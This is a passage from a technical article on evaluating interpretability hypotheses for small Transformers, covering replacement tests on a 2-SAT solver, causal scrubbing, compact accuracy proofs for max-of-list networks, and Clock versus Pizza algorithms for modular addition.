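| Replaceability error, amplified | 0.0128 | 0.0029 |
| Replaceability error, not amplified | 0.249 | 0.135 |

The decision trees match the neurons better, as expected from a more flexible description. The error rates for individual neurons are lower than the overall errors, because the axiom counts a formula as a failure if any of the 34 neurons mismatches. If mismatches were independent and equally common across neurons, each neuron would differ from its decision tree on about 0.6% of formulas and from its disjunction on about 1.1%.

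The disjunctions describe the neurons less accurately than the decision trees do, but they score better on replaceability, meaning that they reproduce the network's answers more often. This is probably because the disjunctions together cover all 32 assignments. A formula is satisfiable exactly when at least one of the 32 satisfies it, so a program that checks them all and answers SAT if any neuron is on solves 2-SAT perfectly. The decision trees have no neuron for two of the assignments, TFTFF and TTTFT (the letters give the values of the five variables in order). If one of these is the only assignment that satisfies a formula, the decision-tree program can wrongly answer UNSAT.

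But this also makes the 0.0029 much weaker evidence about the neurons. A perfect solver disagrees with the network exactly when the network is wrong, which happens on 0.24% of formulas. So any perfect solver would get a replaceability error near 0.0029 if the final step turned its output into the right answer, whether or not the network's neurons worked that way. The equivalence errors of 0.182 and 0.309 are better evidence of what the neurons compute, and they favour the decision trees.

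The result also depends on amplification. To replace the neurons, $\gamma$ has to turn each "on" or "off" back into a number, and Palumbo and colleagues amplified these numbers. Without the amplification, the replaceability error rises to 0.249 for the decision trees and 0.135 for the disjunctions. On a balanced dataset, a program that always answered SAT would disagree with the network on about half of the formulas, roughly twice the decision trees' error.

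Amplification may help because the output layer adds up the neurons' activations. A formula with a single satisfying assignment may turn on only a few neurons, and at ordinary strength their sum may be too small to produce a SAT output. In the real network, activations can vary in strength between formulas, and an on-or-off description discards this variation. Amplification makes each active neuron add more to the sum, so the output layer behaves more like the hypothesised rule, in which any one active neuron is enough for SAT. The good replaceability figures therefore apply to the hypothesised program with amplified activations, and don't show that on-or-off values at the network's usual scale are enough.

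Average activations have a similar weakness. A neuron's label can describe how strongly it responds, on average, when a particular assignment satisfies the formula, but none of these labels holds for every formula. For every neuron, Palumbo and colleagues found a formula on which its response goes against its average response to an assignment. The averages are still useful for forming hypotheses about the neurons.

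### Why separate steps can pass and the whole can fail

Testing each step separately is not enough to validate the whole program, because a component test gives each step the network's own previous state. In the complete program, the step receives the output of the previous hypothesised step instead.

For equivalence, there is at least a weak guarantee. Suppose that every step up to $i$ passes the component test on some input. The first step then produces the state that $\alpha_1$ finds in the network. The second step therefore receives the same state that it received in its component test, so it also produces the right result, and so on up to step $i$. The complete program can go wrong only on inputs where at least one component test fails, which gives

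$$\Pr[\text{prefix mismatch at } i] \;\le\; \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 + \dots + \varepsilon_i$$

Palumbo and colleagues bound the program's failure rate by the sum of its steps' failure rates. This bound becomes useless fairly quickly as steps are added. For twenty steps that each fail on 5% of inputs, it is 100%. The largest single step's failure rate is not a valid bound, since different steps can fail on different inputs.

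For replaceability, even the sum doesn't work without further assumptions. To see why, consider a tiny network whose input is 0 or 1. Its first component passes the number on unchanged, and its second component answers whether the number is odd. A researcher proposes a program with two wrong steps:

- Step 1 adds 2 to the number.
- Step 2 answers "odd" only if the number is exactly 1.

If we replace only the first component, the second one receives 2 or 3 instead of 0 or 1. Its output is still correct, because adding 2 doesn't change whether a number is odd. If we replace only the second component, step 2 receives 0 or 1 and its output is also correct, so each replacement on its own has zero error. But if we replace both, step 2 receives 2 or 3, never outputs "odd", and gets half of the inputs wrong.

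The equivalence test would detect this, because step 1 produces the wrong number every time. So the extra assumption can be that the earlier steps pass the component equivalence test. If they do, the last step receives the same input in both replacement tests, and the prefix replaceability error is at most the sum of the earlier steps' equivalence errors and the last step's component replaceability error.

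The 2-SAT solver is a favourable case for this argument. On the tested formulas, the first step had no mismatches in clause content, so the second step receives the same clauses from the program as from the network's state. Its component and prefix tests should therefore agree.

It also explains how replacing more of the network can change fewer answers. Replacing the first block alone changes the answer on up to 4.18% of formulas, but replacing everything up to the 34 neurons with the disjunction program changes it on at most 0.29%. When the program covers both steps, it passes the list of clauses directly to the second step, without having to build clause vectors that the network's second block can read. This avoids the problems with the clause vectors and the readout token, so the 0.29% figure is not evidence that the first replacement is accurate.

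### Interchange interventions and causal scrubbing

Other researchers test hypothesised algorithms with vectors taken from the network itself. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops a general theory of when a readable algorithm faithfully simplifies a network. The main experimental tool is the *interchange intervention*. A researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies part of its internal state from one run into the other, and makes the matching swap in the algorithm. The hypothesis passes if the network and the algorithm then give the same answer. Asiaee notes that researchers use the resulting accuracy, the share of swaps that pass, as a graded measure of faithfulness.

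On the 2-SAT solver, one could copy the vector for formula B's fourth clause into a run on formula A. The parsing hypothesis predicts that the network will then answer as if A contained B's fourth clause. The network might give a different answer if the readout token had already collected information about A's original fourth clause, so this experiment could help explain the 4.18%. It would also avoid the artificial vectors that $\gamma$ builds, although the network would still never have produced this combination of vectors by itself.

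The test is limited in practice because the researcher has to decide which part of the network to match with which part of the algorithm. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* warns that testing the wrong matches can miss a causal structure that is there. The wrong choice of $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ can also miss it, so a failed test doesn't necessarily mean that the algorithm is wrong.

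*Causal scrubbing*, a method from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses a hypothesis to decide which changes to a network should be harmless. Redwood Research calls these changes behaviour-preserving resampling ablations. If the parsing hypothesis is right, the network should do just as well when the vector for a clause is replaced with one from another formula that has the same clause in the same place. The method makes all the swaps that the hypothesis permits and measures how much the network's average performance falls. As Geiger and colleagues point out, it uses the hypothesised algorithm only to choose the swaps and never intervenes on the algorithm itself.

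A test based on average performance can miss a false hypothesis. Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing*, give an example with two input bits, where the right answer is 1 if the bits differ and 0 otherwise. Their model returns the first bit, so it is wrong half the time. The false hypothesis is that it returns the second bit. Causal scrubbing keeps the second bit and resamples the first, which makes the model's answer random. This corrects some answers and spoils as many others, so the model is still wrong half the time and the hypothesis gets a perfect score. Palumbo and colleagues' replacement tests avoid this problem because they compare the answers on each input. A program that returned the second bit would disagree with this model on half of the inputs.

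In a comment on that post, a developer of causal scrubbing suggested searching for the permitted swaps that make a hypothesis look worst, instead of averaging over all of them, which would bring the test closer to a worst-case check. The reply from the post's side was that this should avoid the cancellation in the post's examples, but that a maximum may give less information about *how* wrong a hypothesis is.

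A deeper objection is that causal scrubbing can accept a hypothesis that is only *extensionally equivalent* to the model's algorithm, meaning that the two give the same output for every input but may work differently inside. In another example from Scheurer and colleagues, the model computes whether $1/x_0 < 1/x_1$ for positive numbers, and the hypothesis is that it checks whether $x_0 > x_1$. The two conditions always agree on positive numbers, so causal scrubbing accepts the hypothesis even though the model takes reciprocals first. The equivalence also depends on the inputs. For $x_0 = 1$ and $x_1 = -1$, $x_0 > x_1$ is true but $1/x_0 < 1/x_1$ is false, and a test on positive numbers would not reveal this difference.

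Palumbo and colleagues answer this objection with the equivalence axioms, which work when the difference is visible between components. Two perfect 2-SAT solvers have the same outputs, but if one goes through assignments and the other follows chains of implications, their intermediate states would differ, and a researcher who compares those states can use the axioms to tell the solvers apart. The objection still holds within a single component. If the researcher treats the whole calculation of $1/x_0 < 1/x_1$ as one step, the axioms can't distinguish it from $x_0 > x_1$ either. Splitting the step in two would expose the reciprocals, provided that the abstraction map reads the intermediate values as well as the final comparison.

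## Finding the maximum of a list: from attention to proved accuracy

Palumbo and colleagues used sampled formulas to estimate how often the 2-SAT solver's answers change. A proof can instead account for every input and cover the whole path from the attention scores to the answer, and Gross and colleagues seem to have made the first full attempt at this. They worked out how small Transformers find the largest number in a list, then used that hypothesised algorithm to prove a minimum share of lists that the Transformers get right. They call the results *compact proofs* because the aim is to establish accuracy with much less computation than running a network on every input.

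### The task and the hypothesised algorithm

The input is a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, such as 17, 52, 8, 31, and the correct output is the largest. Each number is one token. The networks have a single attention head and give their answer at the last position, so that position is the only destination that matters. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these networks from different random seeds, each on 384,000 random lists, less than 2.5% of the 16.8 million possible ones. On average, the networks answer 99.92% of all lists correctly.

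The task was chosen as the simplest setting in which to ask whether formal reasoning about a network's behaviour can take less computation than trying every input.

In the hypothesised algorithm, the head attends more to larger numbers, whichever number is at the destination, then copies the numbers it attends to into the output. Gross and colleagues formed this hypothesis by studying one network closely, then measured all 151 networks to confirm it.

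### Five tables

Because the destination is always the last position, the four terms of the token-position decomposition merge into two lookup tables. EQKE contains the part of the score that depends on the source's token, and EQKP contains the part that depends on the source's position. Three more tables describe the effect on the logits. EVOU gives the logits that result from attending to a given token, PVOU gives those that result from attending to a given position, and EU gives the logits that the last token contributes directly, without passing through the head. (The names list the matrices that go into each table: E and P for the token and positional embeddings, then Q, K, V, O and U for query, key, value, output and unembedding.)

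The split between token parts and position parts was partly arbitrary in the 2-SAT solver. Here, Gross and colleagues fix it by convention, moving the average of the four positional embeddings into the token side so that only differences between positions count as positional. Shifting a fixed vector from one side to the other then does not change any of the five tables.

| Table | What it determines | Evidence across the 151 networks |
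|---|---|---|
| EQKE | Score from the source's token | One dominant pattern, in which the score rises with the number |
| EQKP | Score from the source's position | Average size 0.31; accuracy is 0.9993 with the table set to zero and 0.9992 with it intact |
| EVOU | Logits from the attended token | Each number above about 6 raises its own logit most |
| PVOU | Logits from the attended position | Negligible size |
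| EU | Logits directly from the last token | Typical size 2.54, with a negligible effect on performance |

The evidence about EQKE comes from a singular value decomposition, which writes a table as a sum of patterns, each a profile over the rows multiplied by a profile over the columns. A pattern's singular value measures its strength. The strongest pattern in EQKE has a singular value of about 7,800, and the next about 13. In the strongest pattern, the profile over destination tokens is almost flat, and the profile over source tokens rises with the number. Raising the source's number by 1 raises its score by 1.236 on average (after the division by $\sqrt{d}$), which the softmax turns into a factor of $e^{1.236} \approx 3.44$ in attention.

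This is better evidence than a mean attention pattern, because EQKE covers every combination of source and destination token and anyone can search it for exceptions. The summary figures are still averages, so a particular step between two numbers may be smaller than 1.236, and a positional entry may be larger than 0.31.

The head doesn't reliably copy the smallest numbers, but this matters only when the maximum of the list is itself that small. Only $7^4 = 2{,}401$ lists, about one in 7,000, contain no number above 6. The networks get 0.08% of lists wrong on average, so this flaw can explain less than a fifth of their errors. Lists whose largest numbers are close together are an obvious candidate for the rest.

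### What a mean attention weight would hide

Consider the list 40, 39, 39, 39. With the average step, the maximum gets 3.44 times as much attention as each of its competitors. In the list 40, 30, 30, 30, it gets $e^{12.36}$ times as much, a factor of about 233,000. The attention weights on the maximum are

$$\frac{3.44}{3.44+3} \approx 0.53 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{e^{12.36}}{e^{12.36}+3} > 0.9999$$

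Most random lists are like the second one. If every step multiplied attention by exactly 3.44, the mean weight on the largest number over all lists would be about 0.98 (counting tied copies together). Only 252 lists, about one in 67,000, consist of a maximum and three copies of the number just below it, so the mean would hardly change even if the head gave the maximum no attention in any of them.

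The answer on such lists is much less secure than a mean of 0.98 suggests. Across the networks, attending to a number raises its logit above the others by 21.68 on average. In the list 40, 39, 39, 39, the head puts 53% of its attention on 40 and 47% on the three 39s, so the two effects largely cancel and leave 40 ahead of 39 by only about 1.5. Entries of the direct path have a typical size of 2.54, so the direct path could decide the answer here, even though it contributes almost nothing to average performance.

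The positional scores could also matter. If position lowers the maximum's score by 0.31 and raises each competitor's by 0.31, the weight on 40 drops from 0.53 to 0.38, and the network would probably answer 39. Setting the positional scores to zero tests their effect on average accuracy, so it can't rule out this error.

### Turning the hypothesis into a proof

Each proof has two parts. The first is a mathematical argument about all networks with this architecture, whatever their weights. It establishes that a certain calculation $C$ never overstates a network's accuracy:

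$$C(M) \;\le\; \Pr_{t}\big[M \text{ answers } t \text{ correctly}\big] \quad \text{for every network } M$$

Here $t$ is a uniformly random list. The second part of the proof is the record of carrying out $C$ on one trained network. This record makes up nearly all of the proof's length, so Gross and colleagues measure length by the number of arithmetic operations.

The hypothesised algorithm helps the researcher choose a good $C$, but it isn't a premise of the proof. If the hypothesis is wrong, the calculation gives a low bound, which is still valid but uninformative. For example, if a network attended to the smallest number, a calculation designed for attention to large numbers would give a bound near 0.

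The parts of the network that the hypothesis doesn't explain are difficult to handle. Researchers often ablate such parts, replacing them with something uninformative such as zero, and check whether the network still performs well. Gross and colleagues instead use *pessimal ablation*, which sets the unexplained parts to the values that hurt performance most, out of those that the inputs could produce. If the answer is still right, it's also right for the values those parts actually take.

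The worst-case calculation has to use the fact that larger numbers get higher attention scores. If the attention weights could take any value, the worst case would put all the weight on a wrong number, and the proved accuracy would be 0%.

### Checking pure sequences instead of all lists

The first of the shorter proofs uses only two parts of the hypothesis, the split into five tables and the small size of the positional ones. It relies on *pure sequences*, which are lists with at most three distinct numbers: the maximum, the number at the last position and one other. For example, to prove that the network is right on [5, 20, 60, 40], it's enough to check [5, 5, 60, 40] and [20, 20, 60, 40].

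To see why, pick any wrong answer. Let $v_t$ be the amount by which attending to the number $t$ favours that wrong answer over the right one, and let $w_t$ be the exponential of its attention score. The head's total push towards the wrong answer is the average of the $v_t$, weighted by the $w_t$. The numbers 60 and 40 appear in all three lists, so let $A$ be their contribution to the numerator of this average and $B$ their contribution to the denominator. Leaving position aside, the push is

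$$\frac{A + w_5 v_5 + w_{20} v_{20}}{B + w_5 + w_{20}}$$

for the mixed list, and

$$\frac{A + 2w_5 v_5}{B + 2w_5} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{A + 2w_{20} v_{20}}{B + 2w_{20}}$$

for the two pure ones. Adding the numerators of the two pure fractions, and separately their denominators, gives exactly twice the numerator and twice the denominator of the mixed fraction. A fraction built in this way always lies between the two it came from, as long as the denominators are positive. The push in the mixed list therefore can't exceed the larger push in the pure lists. The direct path adds the same amount in all three cases because the last number is the same. So if the network is right on both pure lists, it's right on the mixed one.

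Gross and colleagues call this a convexity property and prove a version that includes position. They consider the least favourable order of the numbers for the positional scores. For PVOU, they assume all attention goes to the worst position.

The pure sequences fall into fewer than 200,000 combinations of numbers, compared with 16.8 million lists. For example, there are 10,800 lists with a maximum of 60 that occurs once, a 40 at the end, and two other numbers below 60. If 55 of the 60 possible smaller numbers pass the check, the model is certain to be right on the $3 \times 55^2 = 9{,}075$ lists whose two other numbers are both among those 55. The proof counts the remaining 1,725 as errors, including those that combine one number that passes with one that fails.

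The accuracy proved in this way averages 0.953 across the 151 networks. The calculation takes about $2^{25}$ operations, while brute force takes about $2^{47}$, roughly four million times as many. The calculation is called the cubic proof because the number of operations grows with the cube of the vocabulary size.

The cubic proof's advantage over brute force grows with the length of the list. Gross and colleagues trained further networks on lists of 5, 10 and 20 numbers, and the cubic proof gave average accuracy bounds of 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4%, each in under two minutes. For 20 numbers, brute force would need about $2^{148}$ operations, which they estimate is $2^{70}$ times the compute used to train the language model GPT-3.

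### Shorter proofs and weaker bounds

A still shorter proof can't check every combination of three numbers, so it has to use more of the hypothesis. Because the score rises with the number and hardly depends on the destination, one can choose a gap $g$ and treat all numbers at least $g$ below the maximum as a single group. The calculation then combines the highest score in the group with the most harmful copying effect in the group, even if no single number has both. If a list contains a smaller number that is closer than $g$ to the maximum, the proof counts the list as an error.

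The gap is necessary because attention to other numbers can strongly favour a wrong answer. When the head attends only to the maximum, the right answer typically leads by at least 7, but attending only to some other number can typically put a wrong answer ahead by as much as 43. If both effects occurred in one list, the maximum would need an attention weight above $43/50 = 0.86$ for the right answer to win. In the list 40, 39, 39, 39, its weight is only 0.53.

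The gap also limits what such a proof can achieve, however good the network is. The share of lists in which every number is either equal to the maximum or at least $g$ below it is about

$$\left(\frac{65-g}{64}\right)^4$$

For a gap of 6, this is 0.72, close to the average bound of 0.702 from the best-known version of the sub-cubic proof. The real calculation can use different gaps for different cases, but the comparison suggests that the proof sets aside most of the missing 30% of lists and that the network gets few of them wrong.

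Reaching even 0.702 takes some care, because the calculation often needs the minimum of a sum $f(x,y) + g(y,z)$, and trying every combination of $x$, $y$ and $z$ would again take cubic time. Minimising each function separately is faster, but it can use one value of $y$ for $f$ and another for $g$.

Suppose $f$ is 10 when $y=1$ and −10 when $y=2$. Suppose $g$ is −10 when $y=1$ and 10 when $y=2$, plus a small term that depends on $z$, ranges from −1 to 1 and averages zero. The true minimum of the sum is −1, but adding the separate minima, −10 and −11, gives −21. The *mean+diff trick* avoids most of this loss. It first averages $g$ over $z$ and adds this average to $f$, which gives 0 for both values of $y$. It then adds the lowest deviation of $g$ from its average, −1. The result is −1, which is the true minimum, and no step involves all three variables.

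| Proof | Average proved accuracy | Operations (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 0.9992 | $2^{47}$ |
| Cubic | 0.953 | $2^{25}$ |
| Sub-cubic | 0.702 | $2^{21}$ |
| Sub-cubic without mean+diff | 0.349 | $2^{21}$ |
| Main pattern of EQKE, careful error bound | 0.675 | $2^{22}$ |
| Main pattern of EQKE, simple error bound | 0.284 | $2^{22}$ |
| Main pattern of EU, careful error bound | 0.633 | $2^{21}$ |
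| Main pattern of EU, simple error bound | 0.0000034 | $2^{21}$ |

In the last four rows, Gross and colleagues replace a table with its main pattern and bound the error this causes. The accuracy bound in the last row amounts to about 57 of the 16.8 million lists. There are 64 lists that repeat one number four times, and the head doesn't reliably copy about seven of the smallest numbers. So this proof probably covers only lists in which all four numbers are the same, where attention can't favour a wrong number.

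Every figure in the table is a guaranteed lower bound on average accuracy, so a model with a bound of 0.953 could still be wrong on up to 4.7% of lists. Worst-case assumptions apply only to the parts of the network that the hypothesis does not explain.

Because the proofs count lists group by group, one can reweight the groups to get a bound for another distribution, though that bound may be much worse. For example, if a network were used to compare readings that never differ by more than five, the sub-cubic proof would count most of its input lists as errors. Mean accuracy on random lists would also be a poor guide to the network's accuracy on those readings.

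The proof also assumes exact real arithmetic, whereas computers round numbers at every step. Gross and colleagues expect that existing methods can bound the rounding errors, but they leave this to future work.

### How small errors compound

The table EQKE is the product of four matrices: the destination-side token embeddings, the query matrix, the key matrix and the source-side token embeddings. Multiplying them takes more time than a very short proof allows. Gross and colleagues therefore separated the strong patterns from the remainder, which is also a product of four matrices that look like noise.

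The remainder is almost harmless. In the network that they studied most closely, entries in the same row of the remainder differ by at most 1.85. After division by $\sqrt{32}$, this is 0.33, about a quarter of the average score difference between one number and the next. But finding the figure of 1.85 requires the multiplication that the proof is supposed to avoid. Several cheaper methods give a bound on it, with very different results:

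| Method | Bound on the difference | In steps from one number to the next |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying out the matrices | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Bounding row differences, with the two strongest patterns of each matrix removed | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Largest singular value of the product | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Product of the four largest singular values | 43 | 6 |
| Bounding row differences one matrix at a time | 97 | 14 |
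| Product of the four Frobenius norms | 2,732 | 391 |

The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Two numbers in a list can differ by at most 63 steps, so an error of 391 steps could reverse any comparison, and a proof that allowed for it would guarantee nothing. A proof that allows for an error of 14 steps can't cover lists with a smaller number within 14 of the maximum. Only about 37% of lists have no such number, and the corresponding proofs guarantee an accuracy of 0.316 on average.

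The bounds grow because they assume the worst case, in which the largest error in each of the four matrices lines up with the largest error in the next. Each multiplication loosens the bound by another factor, so the problem would be worse in a network with more layers. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short, human-readable explanation of why random errors fail to add up across layers. Without such an explanation, a short proof has to assume the worst case.

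A loose bound doesn't refute a hypothesis. All the proofs in the table are about the same networks, which are right on 99.92% of lists, yet the proved lower bound on accuracy ranges from 0.953 to practically zero. A low bound can mean that the hypothesis is false, that it leaves out something important, or that the calculation is crude.

Comparing networks under one fixed calculation is more informative. Gross and colleagues found that networks whose EQKE table is closer to a single pattern tend to get higher bounds. For the simplest calculation of this kind, this closeness explains 41% of the variation in the bounds. The relationship reverses across different calculations, because calculations that use more of the hypothesis also compress the network more and lose more detail.

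A proof has to be both short and tight to support a hypothesis. A tight bound alone isn't enough, because brute force gives the exact accuracy with no hypothesis at all. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a paper on how to judge interpretations of networks, presents compact proofs as a way to assess the accuracy and simplicity of explanations that researchers have found by other methods. By that standard, the support here is good but incomplete. Gross and colleagues could not much shorten the part of the proof about copying, which they take as a sign that they don't fully understand how EVOU works. They also report that the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insight into the networks.

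### Estimates that treat errors as unrelated

As one remedy, Gross and colleagues suggest that future work could give up the guarantee and replace worst-case ablations with heuristic estimates of what typically happens. They refer to *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* by Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), which treats quantities as unrelated until someone finds a reason to think otherwise.

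Unrelated errors partly cancel. If 32 errors each have a typical size of 1, their sum is 32 in the worst case, but its typical size is only $\sqrt{32} \approx 5.7$. Multiplying four matrices involves three rounds of such sums, so the difference between the worst-case and typical error becomes very large.

The published figures for the remainder of EQKE allow a rough test. The product of its four Frobenius norms is 1,932. If the matrices were unrelated, each of the three multiplications should reduce the expected norm by a factor of $\sqrt{32}$:

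$$\frac{1932}{(\sqrt{32})^3} \approx 10.7$$

The actual norm is about 12. Assuming independence gives an estimate within about 11% of that, while the worst-case rule is too high by a factor of 160.

An estimate like this can be wrong when training has created a relationship that the researcher missed. In the 2-SAT solver, the preference for certain positions and the penalty on parentheses largely cancel, so a researcher who treated them as unrelated would misjudge their combined effect. An estimate of typical size also doesn't rule out a particular list on which the errors reinforce each other.

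The Alignment Research Center, which funded the work on compact proofs, has continued in this direction. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes a way to estimate a network's expected loss, the average error that training tries to reduce, without running the network on any inputs. For wide MLPs with random weights, the method is substantially more efficient than Monte Carlo sampling, which runs the network on random inputs and averages the results. The paper supports this with theory and experiments.

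Random weights are a favourable case because they are unrelated by construction, whereas training gives weights structure. The networks in this study also have no attention. The result is therefore encouraging for the general approach, but it doesn't yet provide an estimate for a Transformer that finds the maximum of a list.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* also outlines how the research developed. In 2022, Christiano and colleagues asked whether a general framework for such estimates exists and introduced cumulant propagation, which carries summary statistics such as means and variances through a calculation one step at a time. In 2025, Wu and Hilton studied methods for estimating very low probabilities, and Neyman and colleagues conjectured that an estimate based on a network's internal mechanism can always match or beat any other estimation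 procedure.

A good estimate would help most with rare events. A random sample of 10,000 lists has an 86% chance of containing none of the 252 lists like 40, 39, 39, 39. Sampling would then provide no direct information about them, but an estimate based on the tables could at least identify them as the lists where the maximum has the smallest lead.

### Group-operation networks

Researchers have since applied compact proofs to networks with nonlinear hidden layers, including some that do modular addition. One of these studies used proofs to help settle a disagreement about which algorithm a network had learned.

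These networks learn the operation of a *group*. A group is a set with an associative rule for combining any two elements into a third, an identity element, and an inverse for each element. For example, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects form a group, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. The network receives two elements, $x$ and $y$, and must output their combination $xy$. It has one hidden layer and no attention. Chughtai and colleagues concluded in 2023 that such networks represent the elements as matrices and compose them. Stander and colleagues studied the same task and argued in 2024 for a different algorithm based on cosets, which are shifted copies of a smaller group inside the larger one.

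Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, reported structure that both accounts had overlooked. In their explanation, the network's logit for a candidate answer $z$ is approximately a function of $x^{-1} z y^{-1}$ alone, where $x^{-1}$ is the inverse of $x$. This combination is the identity element exactly when $z = xy$, so the network gets every pair right if it gives the identity the highest value.

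The symmetry makes a shorter proof possible. If a network followed the explanation exactly, the right answer would have the same lead for all 14,400 pairs of rearrangements, so checking one pair would be enough. The real network deviates somewhat, so Wu and colleagues use the explanation to construct an idealised network, calculate the lead of its right answers, and bound how far the real network's logits can be from the idealised ones. If the lead is too large for that difference to overturn, the real network must be right on that pair.

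They also require the proof to be valid whatever explanation the researcher supplies. A false explanation can lower the bound but can't raise it above the true accuracy. Without this condition, someone could assert that a network is accurate and get the same claim back as the result of the calculation.

For the rearrangements of five objects, the calculation ran three times faster than brute force, and it proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the trained networks. Wu and colleagues could not obtain any useful bound from the two earlier explanations alone. This suggests that those explanations are incomplete, though a better calculation might still produce a useful bound from them. The speed-up is small next to the factor of four million for the cubic proof, and 14,400 pairs are easy to check directly, so the proof is valuable as a test of the explanation.

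For the 45% of networks with a proved accuracy of at least 95%, the test is strong evidence that the explanation captures most of what determines their answers. The other 55% may work in a different way, or they may deviate from the ideal in ways that don't affect their answers but that the calculation has to treat as harmful.

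## Modular addition: what constant or varying attention can show

Modular addition is another group operation, and researchers have studied it at length in Transformers that do have attention. The network receives two whole numbers, $a$ and $b$, and must output the remainder when their sum is divided by a fixed number $p$. With $p = 113$, for example, 100 + 50 gives 37. There are only $113^2 = 12{,}769$ pairs, so researchers can test a network on all of them, but they still disagree about which algorithm these networks learn and what attention contributes to it.

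### The trigonometric algorithm

In 2023, Nanda and colleagues proposed an algorithm for a one-layer Transformer with $p = 113$. The input is "$a\ b\ =$", and the network answers at the equals sign. As Palumbo and colleagues summarise it, the algorithm has three steps:

1. The embedding places each number on several circles. On the circle with frequency $k$, the number $a$ sits at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, so its coordinates are $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$. The network uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
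2. The attention layer and the input layer of the MLP compute the cosine and sine of the summed angle, using identities such as $\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y$.
3. For each candidate answer $c$, the rest of the network computes $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, adds up the results for the five frequencies, and picks the $c$ with the highest total.

The cosine in step 3 reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer, whatever the frequency. With a single frequency, the best wrong answer would be almost as high, at $\cos(2\pi/113) \approx 0.998$. Different wrong answers have high cosines at different frequencies, so adding the cosines widens the gap.

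Step 2 has to multiply a quantity that depends on $a$ by one that depends on $b$. Attention can do this in principle, because a head multiplies each value vector by an attention weight, and both can depend on the tokens. But researchers disagree about where the multiplication happens. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) attributes it to attention, while *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) attributes it to the MLP. Palumbo and colleagues treat attention and the MLP's input layer as one unit.

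### Clock and Pizza

Zhong and colleagues call the trigonometric algorithm the *Clock* because it adds angles the way a clock hand adds hours. They trained one-layer Transformers with $p = 59$, some with ordinary learned attention and some with constant attention, where every weight has the same value on every input. A constant head can only add the two embeddings, so it can't multiply them. Zhong and colleagues found that networks with constant attention use another procedure, which they call the *Pizza*.

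On a 12-hour clock face, the Clock algorithm adds 10 and 3 by adding their angles, 300° and 90°. This gives 390°, which is the same as 30°, or one o'clock. The Pizza algorithm instead takes the midpoint of the straight line between 10 and 3, which lies in the direction of 15° at 0.26 of the radius from the centre. Doubling that angle also gives 30°.

In general, with $w$ for the angle between neighbouring numbers, the midpoint is

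$$\cos\!\big(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big)\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big)$$

The factor in front can be negative, which turns the direction by 180°. Doubling makes that a full turn, so it has no effect on the answer. An MLP can do the doubling approximately with absolute values, since $|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$. The two procedures therefore give different logits for a candidate $c$:

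$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \big|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big|\,\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor in the Pizza makes it unreliable for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On the 12-hour clock, the pairs 4 and 10 and 1 and 7 both have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums are 2 and 8. When $p$ is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but the right answer still has only a small lead when two numbers are nearly opposite. Several circles help, because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle usually isn't on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a network with constant attention, its accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

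### Telling the two apart

Zhong and colleagues used two measures to classify networks automatically. One, *gradient symmetricity*, is the average cosine similarity between a logit's gradients with respect to the embeddings of $a$ and $b$. Each gradient is the direction of change in the embedding that raises the logit fastest. The measure is 1 if the two gradients always point the same way. The Clock should score low because it relies on products, in which the effect of changing one factor depends on the other.

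*Distance irrelevance* uses the logit of the right answer, $L_{ab}$. It compares the spread among pairs with the same difference $a-b$ to the spread among all pairs:

$$q = \frac{\tfrac{1}{p}\sum_{d}\mathrm{std}\{L_{ab} : a-b=d\}}{\mathrm{std}\{L_{ab}\}}$$

A low value means that the logit depends mainly on $a-b$, as the Pizza predicts. Their two example networks scored as follows:

| Measure | Constant attention | Learned attention |
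|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.994 | 0.334 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

They also trained networks with a mixture of constant and learned attention. Networks with mostly constant attention tended to score as Pizzas, and those with mostly learned attention as Clocks. The change between the two was fairly sharp and came at a higher share of learned attention in wider networks.

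This is a tendency, and Zhong and colleagues report an exception. After several tries, they obtained a wide network with fully learned attention that scored 0.995 on gradient symmetricity and 0.156 on distance irrelevance, which makes it a Pizza by their definition. The classification also leaves out most of their one-layer networks, because only 34% had circular embeddings and neither procedure describes the rest.

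Gradient symmetricity is weaker evidence for the Pizza than it appears in the table. With constant attention, the MLP receives little more than the sum of the two embeddings, and any function of a sum responds equally to a change in either term. The only asymmetry comes from the residual stream, which carries the second number's embedding past the attention layer. A score near 1 therefore comes largely from the architecture, whatever the MLP does with the sum. Zhong and colleagues use gradient symmetricity only to rule out the Clock and treat distance irrelevance as decisive for the Pizza.

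### The case for a single algorithm

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that both kinds of attention lead to the same algorithm. They examined the inputs to the MLP's neurons, before the nonlinear function, in hundreds of trained networks. According to their model, each neuron in the first layer receives approximately

$$\cos(2\pi f a/p + \phi^L) + \cos(2\pi f b/p + \phi^R)$$

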